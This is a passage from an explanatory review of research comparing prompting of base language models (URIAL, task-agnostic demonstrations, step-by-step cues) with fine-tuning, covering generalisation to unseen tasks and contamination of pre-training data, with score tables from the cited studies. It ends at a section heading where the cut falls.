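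However, fine-tuning generalised to second replies much better than prompting did. SkillMix contains only single-turn examples, so neither method showed the models a follow-up question. Second replies still improved as the team fine-tuned on more of these examples, and with Mistral-7B-v0.2 they came close to the official chat model's. Putting the same examples in a prompt made second replies worse.

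A measurement on Mistral-7B-v0.2 suggests a possible reason. For 25 SkillMix answers, the team calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each token between the base model's predictions and those of three altered versions. With URIAL, the predictions differed for the first few tokens and then became almost identical. After fine-tuning, even on three examples, they remained different throughout the answer. Once an answer is under way, its own text may provide the base model with most of the information that the prompt gave. Fine-tuning affects every prediction, including those in parts of a conversation that look nothing like the examples. The measurement covers only single answers, so it does not prove that this is why second replies improved.

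### Why the two verdicts differ

The results of the two studies conflict less than their conclusions. Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL beat fine-tuning on first replies for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two for which Lin and colleagues had reported a win. In both studies, Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored lower than its chat version. Lin and colleagues did not score second replies, but illustrated them with a conversation about a Bloody Mary. In it, Llama-2-7B with URIAL gave a recipe, suggested variations and proposed ten names for the drink, seven of which were "The Bloody Mary", alone or with an adjective such as "Deluxe".

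The newer base models were also compared with stronger chat models. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the score for first replies with URIAL barely changed, from 7.61 to 7.71, while the official chat model's score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Mistral's chat model improved from 7.31 to 8.06 between versions 0.1 and 0.2, while the base model with URIAL got worse. The chat models compared with URIAL in 2023 were early attempts at fine-tuning by companies that soon became better at it. Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason, that URIAL's developers may have chosen demonstrations that suit the older base models available at the time.

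The tests also differ. On the 2023 test, Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 0.06 points below GPT-4 on a five-point scale, which left little room for a better model to show its advantage. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, it scored almost two points below GPT-4. Half of MT-Bench's categories are coding, mathematics, reasoning and extraction, and Lin and colleagues had found open models weak at coding and mathematics, with or without URIAL.

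The grading criteria also overlapped with URIAL's instructions, which were to write well-structured, detailed and engaging answers. Three of the judge's six scores were for clarity, depth and engagement, and models used as judges have biases that can favour this style. But style cannot fully explain the result, because Llama-2-70B with URIAL also beat its chat version on helpfulness and factuality.

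A second grading of the 2023 test shows that the win was fragile. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same 800 ordinary instructions with a newer and stricter version of GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives averages of the five scores other than safety.

| Model | 2023 grading | 2024 grading |
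|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with URIAL | 4.58 | 3.56 |
| Mistral-7B, official chat model | 4.38 | 3.66 |
| Llama-2-70B with URIAL | 4.69 | 3.97 |
| Llama-2-70B, official chat model | 4.60 | 4.07 |

All the scores fell, and the chat models moved narrowly ahead. Both the judge and the chat models' system prompts had changed. In 2023 the chat models used the prompts their developers recommended, which Lin and colleagues thought might make the models overemphasise safety, and in 2024 they used a basic prompt. Either change could have reversed a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

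Singla and colleagues also developed an automatic method for improving prompts. A language model repeatedly revises the demonstrations and the system prompt, using another model's criticism of the resulting answers. With two demonstrations and a system prompt written for each model, Mistral-7B reached 4.06 and Llama-2-70B 4.23, both above their chat versions. Llama-3-8B reached 3.88, below its chat version's 4.07. The method optimises prompts using a language model's judgements, and a language model also graded the results, so human graders might have found a smaller improvement.

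Chat models can also use an optimised prompt. With prompts from the same method, Mistral's chat and base models both scored 4.06, while the chat versions of Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B scored higher than their base models (4.36 against 4.23 and 4.40 against 3.88). URIAL itself is less useful to a chat model. It slightly raised the scores of Llama-2-70B-chat in this test, but on MT-Bench it lowered the first-reply score of Mistral's version 0.2 chat model from 7.92 to 7.58.

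### Evidence from newer models

Two studies from 2025 continue the comparison on models from 2023 and 2024. *RIDE* used demonstrations rewritten in a more effective style, and with them the Mistral-7B-v0.1 base model did better than its official chat version on three datasets. This pair of base and chat models is one of the two on which URIAL had already done well, so the result adds little about stronger chat models.

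*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) tested URIAL on models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and the European EuroLLM, using the 1,000 instructions from 2023 with GPT-4o as the judge. The table again leaves out safety.

| Base model | No demonstrations | URIAL | Official fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
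| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL came within 0.02 points of fine-tuning on EuroLLM 9B but was far behind on both Llama models. This may be because, as Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out, Meta had trained its chat models on people's preferences after instruction tuning and EuroLLM's developers had not. InstructGPT partly fits this pattern, since reinforcement learning put it further ahead of prompting than instruction tuning alone had. Llama-2-70B-chat is an exception, because Meta had used RLHF on it and URIAL still matched it.

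Small models gained from URIAL but remained poor assistants. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.70 with the prompt and 4.20 with fine-tuning, a much wider gap than for the 8B model. This agrees with Anthropic's 2021 finding that larger models make better use of a prompt.

On safety, URIAL nearly matched fine-tuning in the larger models, raising scores from about 2 to 4.79 for Llama 3.1 8B and to 4.98 for EuroLLM 9B. But the smaller Llama 3.2 1B reached only 3.51 with URIAL, against 4.53 for its chat version. When the researchers translated the prompt and the requests into Spanish, the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 1.24 points, although the prompt still contained an example refusal. Fine-tuning did not guarantee safety either, since the official fine-tuned version of EuroLLM 1.7B scored 1.63, well below the 3.23 of the base model with URIAL.

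There appears to be no systematic comparison of this kind for base models released in 2025 and 2026. Recent studies of base and fine-tuned models mostly measure something else. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tests how well models predict human behaviour, and the base models won almost every direct comparison. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) covers 120 pairs of models but does not grade them as assistants. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compares models on a single classification task, detecting illicit advertising, in which fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen beat their base versions with the same 32 demonstrations.

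Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one shows little about whether a prompt can match fine-tuning unless the base model gets a suitable prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given the special markers that its chat version uses for conversations. The experiment did not include a few-shot prompt, which the paper notes would have made a fairer comparison with the chat model.

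Even a reasonable prompt can lead to an underestimate of what a recent base model can do. Wang and colleagues gave four Olmo and Qwen3 base models a standard prompt of four worked mathematics problems, then added a short cue at the start of the answer. The cue raised accuracy by 16 to 43 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the word "Alright" followed by a comma raised accuracy from 52% to 83%. Similar cues changed the results of Olmo's fine-tuned versions by less than two points. Without the cue, most of that 31-point difference could have been mistaken for an improvement that only fine-tuning can provide.

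Recent base models may also be closer to assistants before anyone prompts them. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes Qwen3 base models as giving orderly, informative answers with numbered lists, while Llama-3 base models often repeat definitions or echo the question. The comparison rests on a few printed examples. As with refusals, the cause may be text by other language models in the training data, which *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says cannot be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. If a base model trained on assistants' answers matched its chat version with three demonstrations, some of its performance would come from that training rather than from the prompt.

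## Does a prompt help with kinds of task it does not show?

Most comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning used everyday requests, some of which resembled the demonstrations in the prompt. A stricter test keeps the tested kind of task out of the prompt. In such tests in 2022 and 2023, prompts still improved base models' performance, sometimes by a large margin. Much of the gain seems to have come from the models following the instruction more closely and answering in the right form. Smaller models often got worse at tasks whose answers looked nothing like the demonstrated ones.

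### Eight exercises from other tasks

Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, put the same eight demonstrations before every test question. Both the demonstrations and the questions came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, each with a written definition. They drew the demonstrations from a pool of 756 tasks and tested on 119 tasks in twelve categories that the demonstrations did not cover, with up to 100 questions per task.

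*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), which introduced the collection, also introduced a fine-tuned model, Tk-Instruct. By default, the model's prompt includes the definition of the tested task and two worked examples of it, so the prompt is few-shot even though the task is unseen in fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues ran a stricter test by leaving out those worked examples, giving their models only the definition and eight exercises from other kinds of task.

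The team chose the exercises by four rules and otherwise at random:

1. Each exercise is a classification task whose instruction lists the possible answers. One asks whether an Indian dish is "sweet" or "spicy", gives the dish "Dharwad pedha", and answers "sweet".
2. No two exercises share the same possible answers, because a model might otherwise copy an answer it has seen several times.
3. No exercise is longer than 256 tokens.
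4. Exercises with fewer possible answers come first.

The exercises raised the average score of every base model in the main comparison, with a mean relative improvement of 35%. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, scored higher with the exercises than the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 did without them. GPT-3 with the exercises also scored higher than text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, did without them.

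OpenAI's instruction-tuned models gained less, 12% on average, and the strongest of them, text-davinci-003, gained 9%. In preliminary tests, the exercises lowered the scores of two other instruction-tuned models, OPT-IML and FLAN-T5, and the team left both out of the main comparison. FLAN-T5 tended to copy an answer from one of the exercises. Its developers had trained it on prompts with demonstrations of the task at hand, so it probably treated the exercises as examples of that task.

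The averages also hide large losses. The table shows how many points five base models gained or lost with the exercises on six of the twelve categories.

| Kind of task | GPT-J 6B | OPT-13B | GPT-NeoX 20B | OPT-30B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying remarks in a dialogue | +22.0 | +28.0 | +12.6 | +18.1 | +21.1 |
| Word analogies | +16.9 | +8.4 | +21.2 | +7.3 | +20.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | +5.3 | +29.5 | +13.9 | +22.1 | +2.9 |
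| Writing titles | −4.7 | +9.2 | +5.6 | +6.5 | +5.7 |
| Correcting grammar | −23.3 | −3.6 | −4.0 | −21.0 | +0.8 |
| Rewriting questions | −26.8 | −18.3 | −13.3 | −19.1 | +3.1 |

GPT-3 improved in all twelve categories, by about 8 points on average. The smaller models improved most on tasks with short answers, like those in the exercises, and did much worse at correcting grammar and rewriting questions.

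Part of that loss may come from the scoring. For tasks with free-form answers, the score measures how much the output overlaps with a reference answer. Base models often repeat their input, and an ungrammatical sentence repeated unchanged overlaps heavily with its corrected version. Eight exercises with one-word answers could lower the score by stopping the model from repeating its input without teaching it to correct grammar. Even so, a prompt that helps a small model with one unseen kind of task can harm it on another.

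### What the exercises taught

To find out which parts of the exercises mattered, Ye and colleagues replaced one part at a time and tested GPT-3 on twelve tasks, one from each category.

| Text before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| No exercises | 29.7 |
| Eight exercises from other tasks | 44.2 |
| The same, with random sentences as inputs | 44.3 |
| The same, with random words as answers | 38.3 |
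| The same, with random text as instructions | 31.2 |
| Random instructions, plus a sentence listing the possible answers | 38.9 |
| The eight most similar demonstrations in the pool | 44.2 |
| Four demonstrations of the tested task | 56.7 |
| Four exercises from other tasks and four demonstrations of the tested task | 60.2 |
| Eight demonstrations of the tested task | 61.7 |

Replacing the inputs in the prompt's examples with random sentences did no harm. GPT-3 could learn as much from an example that labelled an unrelated news sentence as "agent" or "customer" as from one that labelled a real line of dialogue, so it wasn't learning how to classify anything. Replacing the instructions with random ones removed nearly all of the benefit, and adding a sentence that listed the possible answers restored about half of it.

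The team thinks the exercises demonstrate a simple pattern: the answer is one of the words in the instruction. A model that learns this pattern relies more on the instruction when it reaches the real question. This would also explain why classification exercises worked better than text-writing exercises, even when the tested task was to write text.

A measurement inside OPT-6.7B offers some support for this explanation, which Ye and colleagues describe as a hypothesis. Attention weights control how much each earlier token contributes to a language model's next prediction. On five writing tasks, the exercises raised attention to the instruction, relative to attention to the input, from 0.62 to 0.68. The change is modest, and it does not prove that attention to the instruction caused the better scores.

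Choosing demonstrations similar to the tested task made little difference. The most similar ones in the pool worked no better than the fixed set, and GPT-3 scored slightly lower, at 42.4, with demonstrations from the same category as the tested task, because it sometimes copied their answers. Demonstrations of the tested task itself helped far more. Eight of them added 32 points, compared with 15 for eight demonstrations from other tasks.

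The 15-point gain is also larger than is typical. The team chose these twelve tasks because GPT-3 and its fine-tuned versions scored very differently on them, so the base model had unusual room to improve. On the full test, the same model gained about 8 points.

The exercises contain no conversation or assistant, so these gains can be explained without the helpful persona that may explain the HHH prompt's effects. The exercises also include no requests that a model should refuse, so they do not help explain why Anthropic's prompted models chose harmless replies in 2021 after a prompt that showed no dangerous requests.

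### "Let's think step by step"

A prompt can also help with many tasks without demonstrating any. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed.

This fits how text prediction works. A model asked for an immediate answer has to produce it in the next few tokens, but a model that first writes down intermediate results can use them as part of the text it is continuing. Kojima and colleagues found that a typical error with the cue was to add unnecessary steps after reaching the correct answer. In one problem, Adam buys 13 fairground tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after a ride, so the ride cost him 9 tickets, or 81 dollars. With the cue,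 text-davinci-002 correctly worked out the 81 dollars, but then subtracted it from the price of all the tickets and answered 36.

The best-known result is text-davinci-002's rise from 17.7% to 78.7% accuracy on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. OpenAI had fine-tuned that model to follow instructions. Base models also improved, but only the largest did so by much.

| Model | Fine-tuned? | Question alone | With the cue | Eight solved problems, answers only | Eight solved problems with reasoning |
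|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | No | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | No | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| PaLM 540B | No | 25.5 | 66.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| text-davinci-001 | Yes | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

With the cue, the largest base GPT-3 still got four problems in five wrong, but the cue helped it more than a prompt showing eight problems of the same kind with only their answers. PaLM, a 540-billion-weight base model from Google, gained 41 percentage points, so the effect does not depend on instruction tuning. The cue made little difference in smaller base models. OPT-13B fell from 3.7% to 2.2%, and the 8-billion-weight version of PaLM rose from 2.1% to 2.4% on GSM8K, a harder set of word problems.

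The same sentence worked on several kinds of problem, though Kojima and colleagues ran most of these tests only on text-davinci-002. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. Adding the sentence raised accuracy from 54% to 88% when the prompts with and without it both ended with "The answer is". On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 69% to 65%. The sentence seems to help when a problem needs intermediate steps that the model can write down, but it adds little when the model only has to recall something.

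In another experiment, the team gave text-davinci-002 worked examples of reasoning from CommonsenseQA and tested it on mathematics. On AQUA-RAT, whose algebra problems are multiple-choice like the examples, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, which is 57% of the gain from worked algebra examples. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the same commonsense examples raised accuracy from 17.7% to 27.0%, only 13% of the gain from worked arithmetic examples. The answer format mattered a great deal, as it had for Ye and colleagues' smaller models.

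These results come from models from 2020 to 2022. In the 2026 experiments on Olmo and Qwen3, much smaller base models responded to such cues, although the prompts also contained worked problems.

### How FLAN and T0 hold out a kind of task

Two projects from 2021 tested whether fine-tuned models generalise to unseen tasks. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2022) describes FLAN, which Google made from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion weights. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes T0, which has 11 billion weights. The T0 team suspected that base models get much of their zero-shot ability from tasks that appear on web pages, and wanted to train a model on such tasks deliberately.

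Keeping a test set out of training is not enough to make its task unseen, since other datasets may contain the same task. Wei and colleagues therefore held out whole groups of datasets. Their test on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, worked like this:

1. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve groups by kind of task, such as translation, summarising and inference.
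2. They removed all seven inference datasets. They also removed the four paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one follows from the other.
3. They fine-tuned LaMDA-PT on the remaining 51 datasets, with ten differently worded instructions written for each.
4. They tested the resulting model on inference, with an instruction and a list of possible answers but no demonstrations.

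One test question gives the premise "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson" and the hypothesis that it's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties. FLAN answers that it is not possible to tell. The researchers trained a separate model for each group of tasks they tested, leaving that group out of the training, so "FLAN" refers to several models.

T0 is a single model trained without four kinds of task: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. Webson and colleagues held out inference partly because people can do it without being taught. They also held out sentence completion because it may be too similar to inference. They acknowledge that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy, and Wei and colleagues call their own grouping of tasks partly subjective.

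Fine-tuning on other tasks helped FLAN and T0 with held-out tasks. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and T0 matched or beat it on 9 of 11, although GPT-3 was sixteen times larger than T0. More varied training also helped, raising FLAN's average on three held-out groups of tasks from 49.9% with one training group to 63.5% with seven.

The two teams got different results with small models. For FLAN, fine-tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. T0's method improved even a model with 3 billion weights. Webson and colleagues suggest this is because their base model had learned by filling gaps in text and their instructions were more varied.

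### What the untuned models could do

These gains come from fine-tuning. With prompting alone, before fine-tuning, the same models scored poorly when the prompt explained the task in ordinary language. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) report that the base model behind T0 averaged 43.2% on T0's eleven held-out datasets, where guessing would give 41.7%. After fine-tuning, T0 averaged 62.5%.

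GPT-3 was far larger but had much the same trouble. Webson and colleagues tried the base model on RTE, an inference test with two possible answers, using ten prompts that people new to the task could easily have followed. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt OpenAI had used, but its median score with the other nine was 53.0%, close to chance.

Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the prompts written for GPT-3 rather than their own instructions, because they considered the model unsuitable for natural instructions before tuning. The GPT-3 prompts often present a task as text to complete.

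With prompts of that sort, the untuned model was sometimes just as good. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference written as unfinished text. An instruction adds little to an unfinished sentence and can even lower the score. T0's median score on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them.

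Prompting alone therefore got a 2021 base model to do an unseen task mainly when someone could rewrite the task as text to continue. Later base models seem to need less help. On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B-v0.2's first replies were almost as good without demonstrations as with URIAL's, though nobody had sorted the requests into seen and unseen kinds.

### Which models generalise best?

FLAN and T0 began from different types of base model, so the teams could not tell how much that affected their results. Wang and colleagues trained new models to find out. They compared three architectures:

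- In a causal decoder, the design of GPT-3, each token can draw only on the tokens before it.
- A non-causal decoder is the same except that tokens within the prompt can also draw on later parts of the prompt.
- An encoder-decoder, the design of T0, has one part that reads the whole prompt in both directions and another that writes the answer.

The models learned either to predict how text continues or to fill in short gaps in it, and all trained on 168 billion tokens of web text. The researchers tested them on T0's held-out datasets and on about thirty datasets collected by the research group EleutherAI, with prompts modelled on those for GPT-3. They then fine-tuned each model on T0's training tasks and tested it again. Guessing would score 32.9% on the EleutherAI tests and 41.7% on T0's.

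| Architecture | Learned by | EleutherAI tests, before tuning | EleutherAI tests, after | T0 tests, before tuning | T0 tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Continuing text | 44.2 | 50.4 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Non-causal decoder | Continuing text | 43.5 | 48.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Continuing text | 39.9 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder | Filling gaps | Not tested | 47.1 | Not tested | 50.3 |
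| Non-causal decoder | Filling gaps | Not tested | 51.0 | Not tested | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | Not tested | 51.3 | Not tested | 60.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the causal decoder trained to continue text did best. The team did not test the fully trained gap-filling models at this stage, because halfway through training those models still scored close to chance on the EleutherAI tests. After fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder trained to fill gaps did best. It had more than twice as many weights as the decoders (11 billion against 4.8 billion), though the team had matched the training computation.

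A base model's prompted performance on unseen tasks is therefore a poor guide to its performance on them after fine-tuning. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues took a causal decoder trained to continue text, trained it further on filling gaps as a non-causal decoder, and then fine-tuned it. It scored 54.9% on T0's tests, compared with 52.1% for a causal decoder given the same amount of extra training on continuing text.

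The scores before tuning confirm that the form of the prompt matters. All three base models scored close to chance on T0's tests but 7 to 11 points above it on EleutherAI's. Some of that difference comes from the datasets, because EleutherAI's collection includes ten of T0's eleven and many others. But on the shared datasets, EleutherAI's prompts, which were modelled on GPT-3's, did better than the average T0 prompt for every model, and the advantage was greatest for untuned causal decoders. OpenAI had adjusted its prompts by hand to get good scores from GPT-3. A base model's zero-shot score can thus depend on whether someone has already tried out prompts on the task.

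### Generalising from a prompt and from fine-tuning

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a model generalises from information in its prompt and from the same information in fine-tuning data. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, a set of invented statements that could not have been in its original training text, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then asked it about things that followed from the statements but did not appear in them.

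Some questions reversed a statement, so the model had to conclude from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Others combined two statements, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The model did better on both kinds of question when its prompt included the statements.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed most on an existing dataset of fictional celebrities. The fine-tuning data gave a name and then a description, such as the director of a certain film, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the data in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it then favoured other names that had followed descriptions in the training data.

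The largest test used 2,200 short articles about an invented world of 110 categories of animals and objects. Prompting was again better than fine-tuning at reversals and at combining facts. Fine-tuning did somewhat better at reversals than it had with isolated statements, possibly because other facts in the articles supported the reversed conclusion. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles stated only the larger category they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that, and prompting had hardly any advantage on these questions.

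Lampinen and colleagues also gave fine-tuning much of the prompt's flexibility. They put the statements in a language model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the prompted one. Like context distillation, the method uses training to preserve what a model can do when a text is in its prompt.

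The study is only indirect evidence about prompted base models, because the prompted version of Gemini was already instruction-tuned. The researchers tested only Gemini, but they consider it reasonable to expect similar results in other models, since others have observed the failures of fine-tuning and the successes of prompting in several models. The answers to their questions also followed from the text in the prompt. An assistant prompt does not determine the answers to new requests in this way. For example, advice about salting pasta water does not imply how to answer a request for a weapon.

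*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact grammar rules, so that researchers can control what the examples contain. Fine-tuning was better at recognising the language in strings like the examples, but the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. Results from prompting also depended more on which tokens the language used than results from fine-tuning did, even when the grammar stayed the same.

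Prompting thus does not always have the advantage that Lampinen and colleagues found, and Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for follow-up questions. The results may differ because a model can look up a fact in its prompt and reason from it, whichever way round the question is asked, but it has to maintain a style of answering after the conversation stops resembling the examples.

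## Were the unseen tasks absent from the training text?

Most of the unseen tasks probably did appear in the training text. FLAN and T0 kept some kinds of task out of fine-tuning, and Ye and colleagues kept them out of the prompt. But the same tasks may have appeared many times in a base model's pre-training text. Researchers have looked for signs of this by comparing old datasets with new ones, changing the rules of familiar tasks, and training a model only on text from before 1931.

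### Leaked questions, familiar formats and familiar skills

Suppose a test asks which city is the capital of Australia and gives four lettered options. A model's training text could have prepared it for this question in several ways.

The training text might contain a test question and its answer, copied from a page about the test. If so, a correct response would show only that the model had memorised the answer.

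If the training text contains thousands of other multiple-choice questions, each followed by the letter of the right option, the model has already learned the format and does not need to learn it from the prompt, even though it has never seen the test question.

The text might also contain no such questions, only articles that call Canberra the capital. The model then has the necessary knowledge but must infer from the prompt that it should pick a letter.

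If test examples appear in the training text, the score is misleading as a measure of almost anything. A familiar task format is a problem mainly for claims about generalisation, because a prompt may seem to teach the model a new task when it only elicits one learned in training. Some reliance on familiar skills is unavoidable, since a short prompt cannot teach a model English or arithmetic.

### Trivia lists as training data

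Radford and colleagues argued in 2019 that web pages contain accidental demonstrations of many tasks. The T0 researchers questioned how accidental these demonstrations are, because many web pages simply list trivia questions with their answers. A model that learns to predict such a page is training on question answering as directly as if a researcher had prepared the data. The T0 researchers hypothesised that such explicit examples play a large role in zero-shot generalisation.

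Demonstrations raised GPT-3's score by only 7 points on TriviaQA but by 27 on WebQuestions, as one would expect if GPT-3 had already learned from web pages how trivia questions work. The two tests may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

T0's success makes the hypothesis plausible but does not confirm it. If fine-tuning on many explicit tasks improves performance on held-out ones, web pages full of such tasks could have a similar effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train one model on web text that includes the question lists and another on the same text without them.

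The T0 team also checked that data for the held-out tasks had not leaked into the pre-training text of T0's base model. Such a check can rule out leaked datasets, but not other text that contains examples of the same skill. The held-out inference task, for instance, is to judge whether one statement follows from another, and ordinary prose is full of passages in which one does.

### Datasets newer than the model

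A dataset published after developers collected a model's training text should not be in that text. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, used this fact to test twelve models released between 2020 and 2023. They wanted to know whether the training text included examples of a task, even if it did not include the test items.

Li and Flanigan had the models label items from sixteen classification datasets and compared each score with the majority baseline, the score from giving every item the most common label. The dataset was older than the model's training text in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without demonstrations. Smaller models fine-tuned on each task did about equally well on old and new datasets, so the newer ones did not appear to be harder.

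A model can be trained on a dataset's text before the dataset is released. The creators of one dataset, FOMC, had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and OpenAI may have used what they submitted to train later versions. Li and Flanigan therefore also asked each model to write training examples for each task, and counted success as a sign of contamination. Excluding the pairs that showed this sign left 51 of the 56 newer pairs. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them, and that model was text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

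Going by the dates of the datasets and models, about 30 of the 51 pairs involve base models, and none of those significantly beat the baseline. This could mean that base models of the time could not do classification tasks that were absent from their training text. But the seven openly available models, five of them base models, averaged close to the baseline even on datasets from before 2021, so they may have been poor at classification with these prompts whether or not the task was new.

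The signs of contamination are clearest in OpenAI's instruction-tuned models. When asked, text-davinci-003 could produce training examples for all nine datasets from before 2021. This evidence is not conclusive, because Li and Flanigan did not require the examples to match real ones, and a capable model might produce a plausible example after training only on descriptions of the task. Base models could not follow the request, so the method cannot detect contamination in them.

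A separate test used Spider, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Some models produced queries identical to those in the dataset, even though the prompt did not name the tables. Models that did this more often also wrote more accurate queries when the prompt included the names. Li and Flanigan could not determine how much of the accuracy came from contamination, because newer models might both have memorised more and be better at writing queries.

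### How much of a newer model's lead is familiarity?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of how a model will be tested to decide how to train it. Unlike training on leaked answers, this is not cheating in their view. For example, developers may add question-and-answer data to the pre-training text because they want a model that answers questions.

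The team tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The tests included MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The prompts included five demonstrations. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

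The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K they used 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap almost disappeared. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so fine-tuning had not simply made all the models alike. The most likely explanation is that the newer models had already practised these tasks in pre-training.

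To test whether newer models had memorised test items or learned the multiple-choice format, researchers presented the same questions in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one. In the cloze version, the prompt contains only the question, and a program checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. A model that had memorised the answers should have an advantage in both versions.

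| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC (school science questions) | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (choose the best ending) | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Newer models scored higher when they chose answers from a list, but not when the same questions appeared as text to continue. They had become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily gaining knowledge. The five or more demonstrations in the prompt were not enough to give the older models the same skill.

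Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples also lowered the scale at which the older models began to beat chance on MMLU, from about that of the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model to about that of the 410-million-weight one. Earlier prompting studies found that only large models did well at certain tasks. Some of their smaller models may have had the necessary knowledge but little training on the format.

### Why recent base models are less raw

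The team chose November 2023 as the dividing line because developers' reports began around then to describe pre-training practices that prepare models for tests. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in the pre-training text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to resemble question answering and similar tasks. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of training text partly by checking which mixtures gave better test scores.

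A model trained on thousands of instructions followed by good responses has received something close to instruction tuning, even if its developers call it a base model. This makes it harder to compare URIAL's results on different generations of base models.

Recent base models may also have learned from text written by other language models, which adds to the problem. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002 (not the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002), as its most important base model. It compares the model to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of radioactive fallout, but describes it as only "relatively" clean.

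Some recent base models behave like assistants when given only a question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some Qwen base models answer mathematics questions best with no template, that is, without the instructions and speaker labels that researchers usually place around a question. GPT-3, by contrast, responded to a bare request with a list of further requests. A likely reason is that Qwen's training text contains many questions followed directly by their answers. A good zero-shot answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that a prompt can make a text predictor do something new.

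### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

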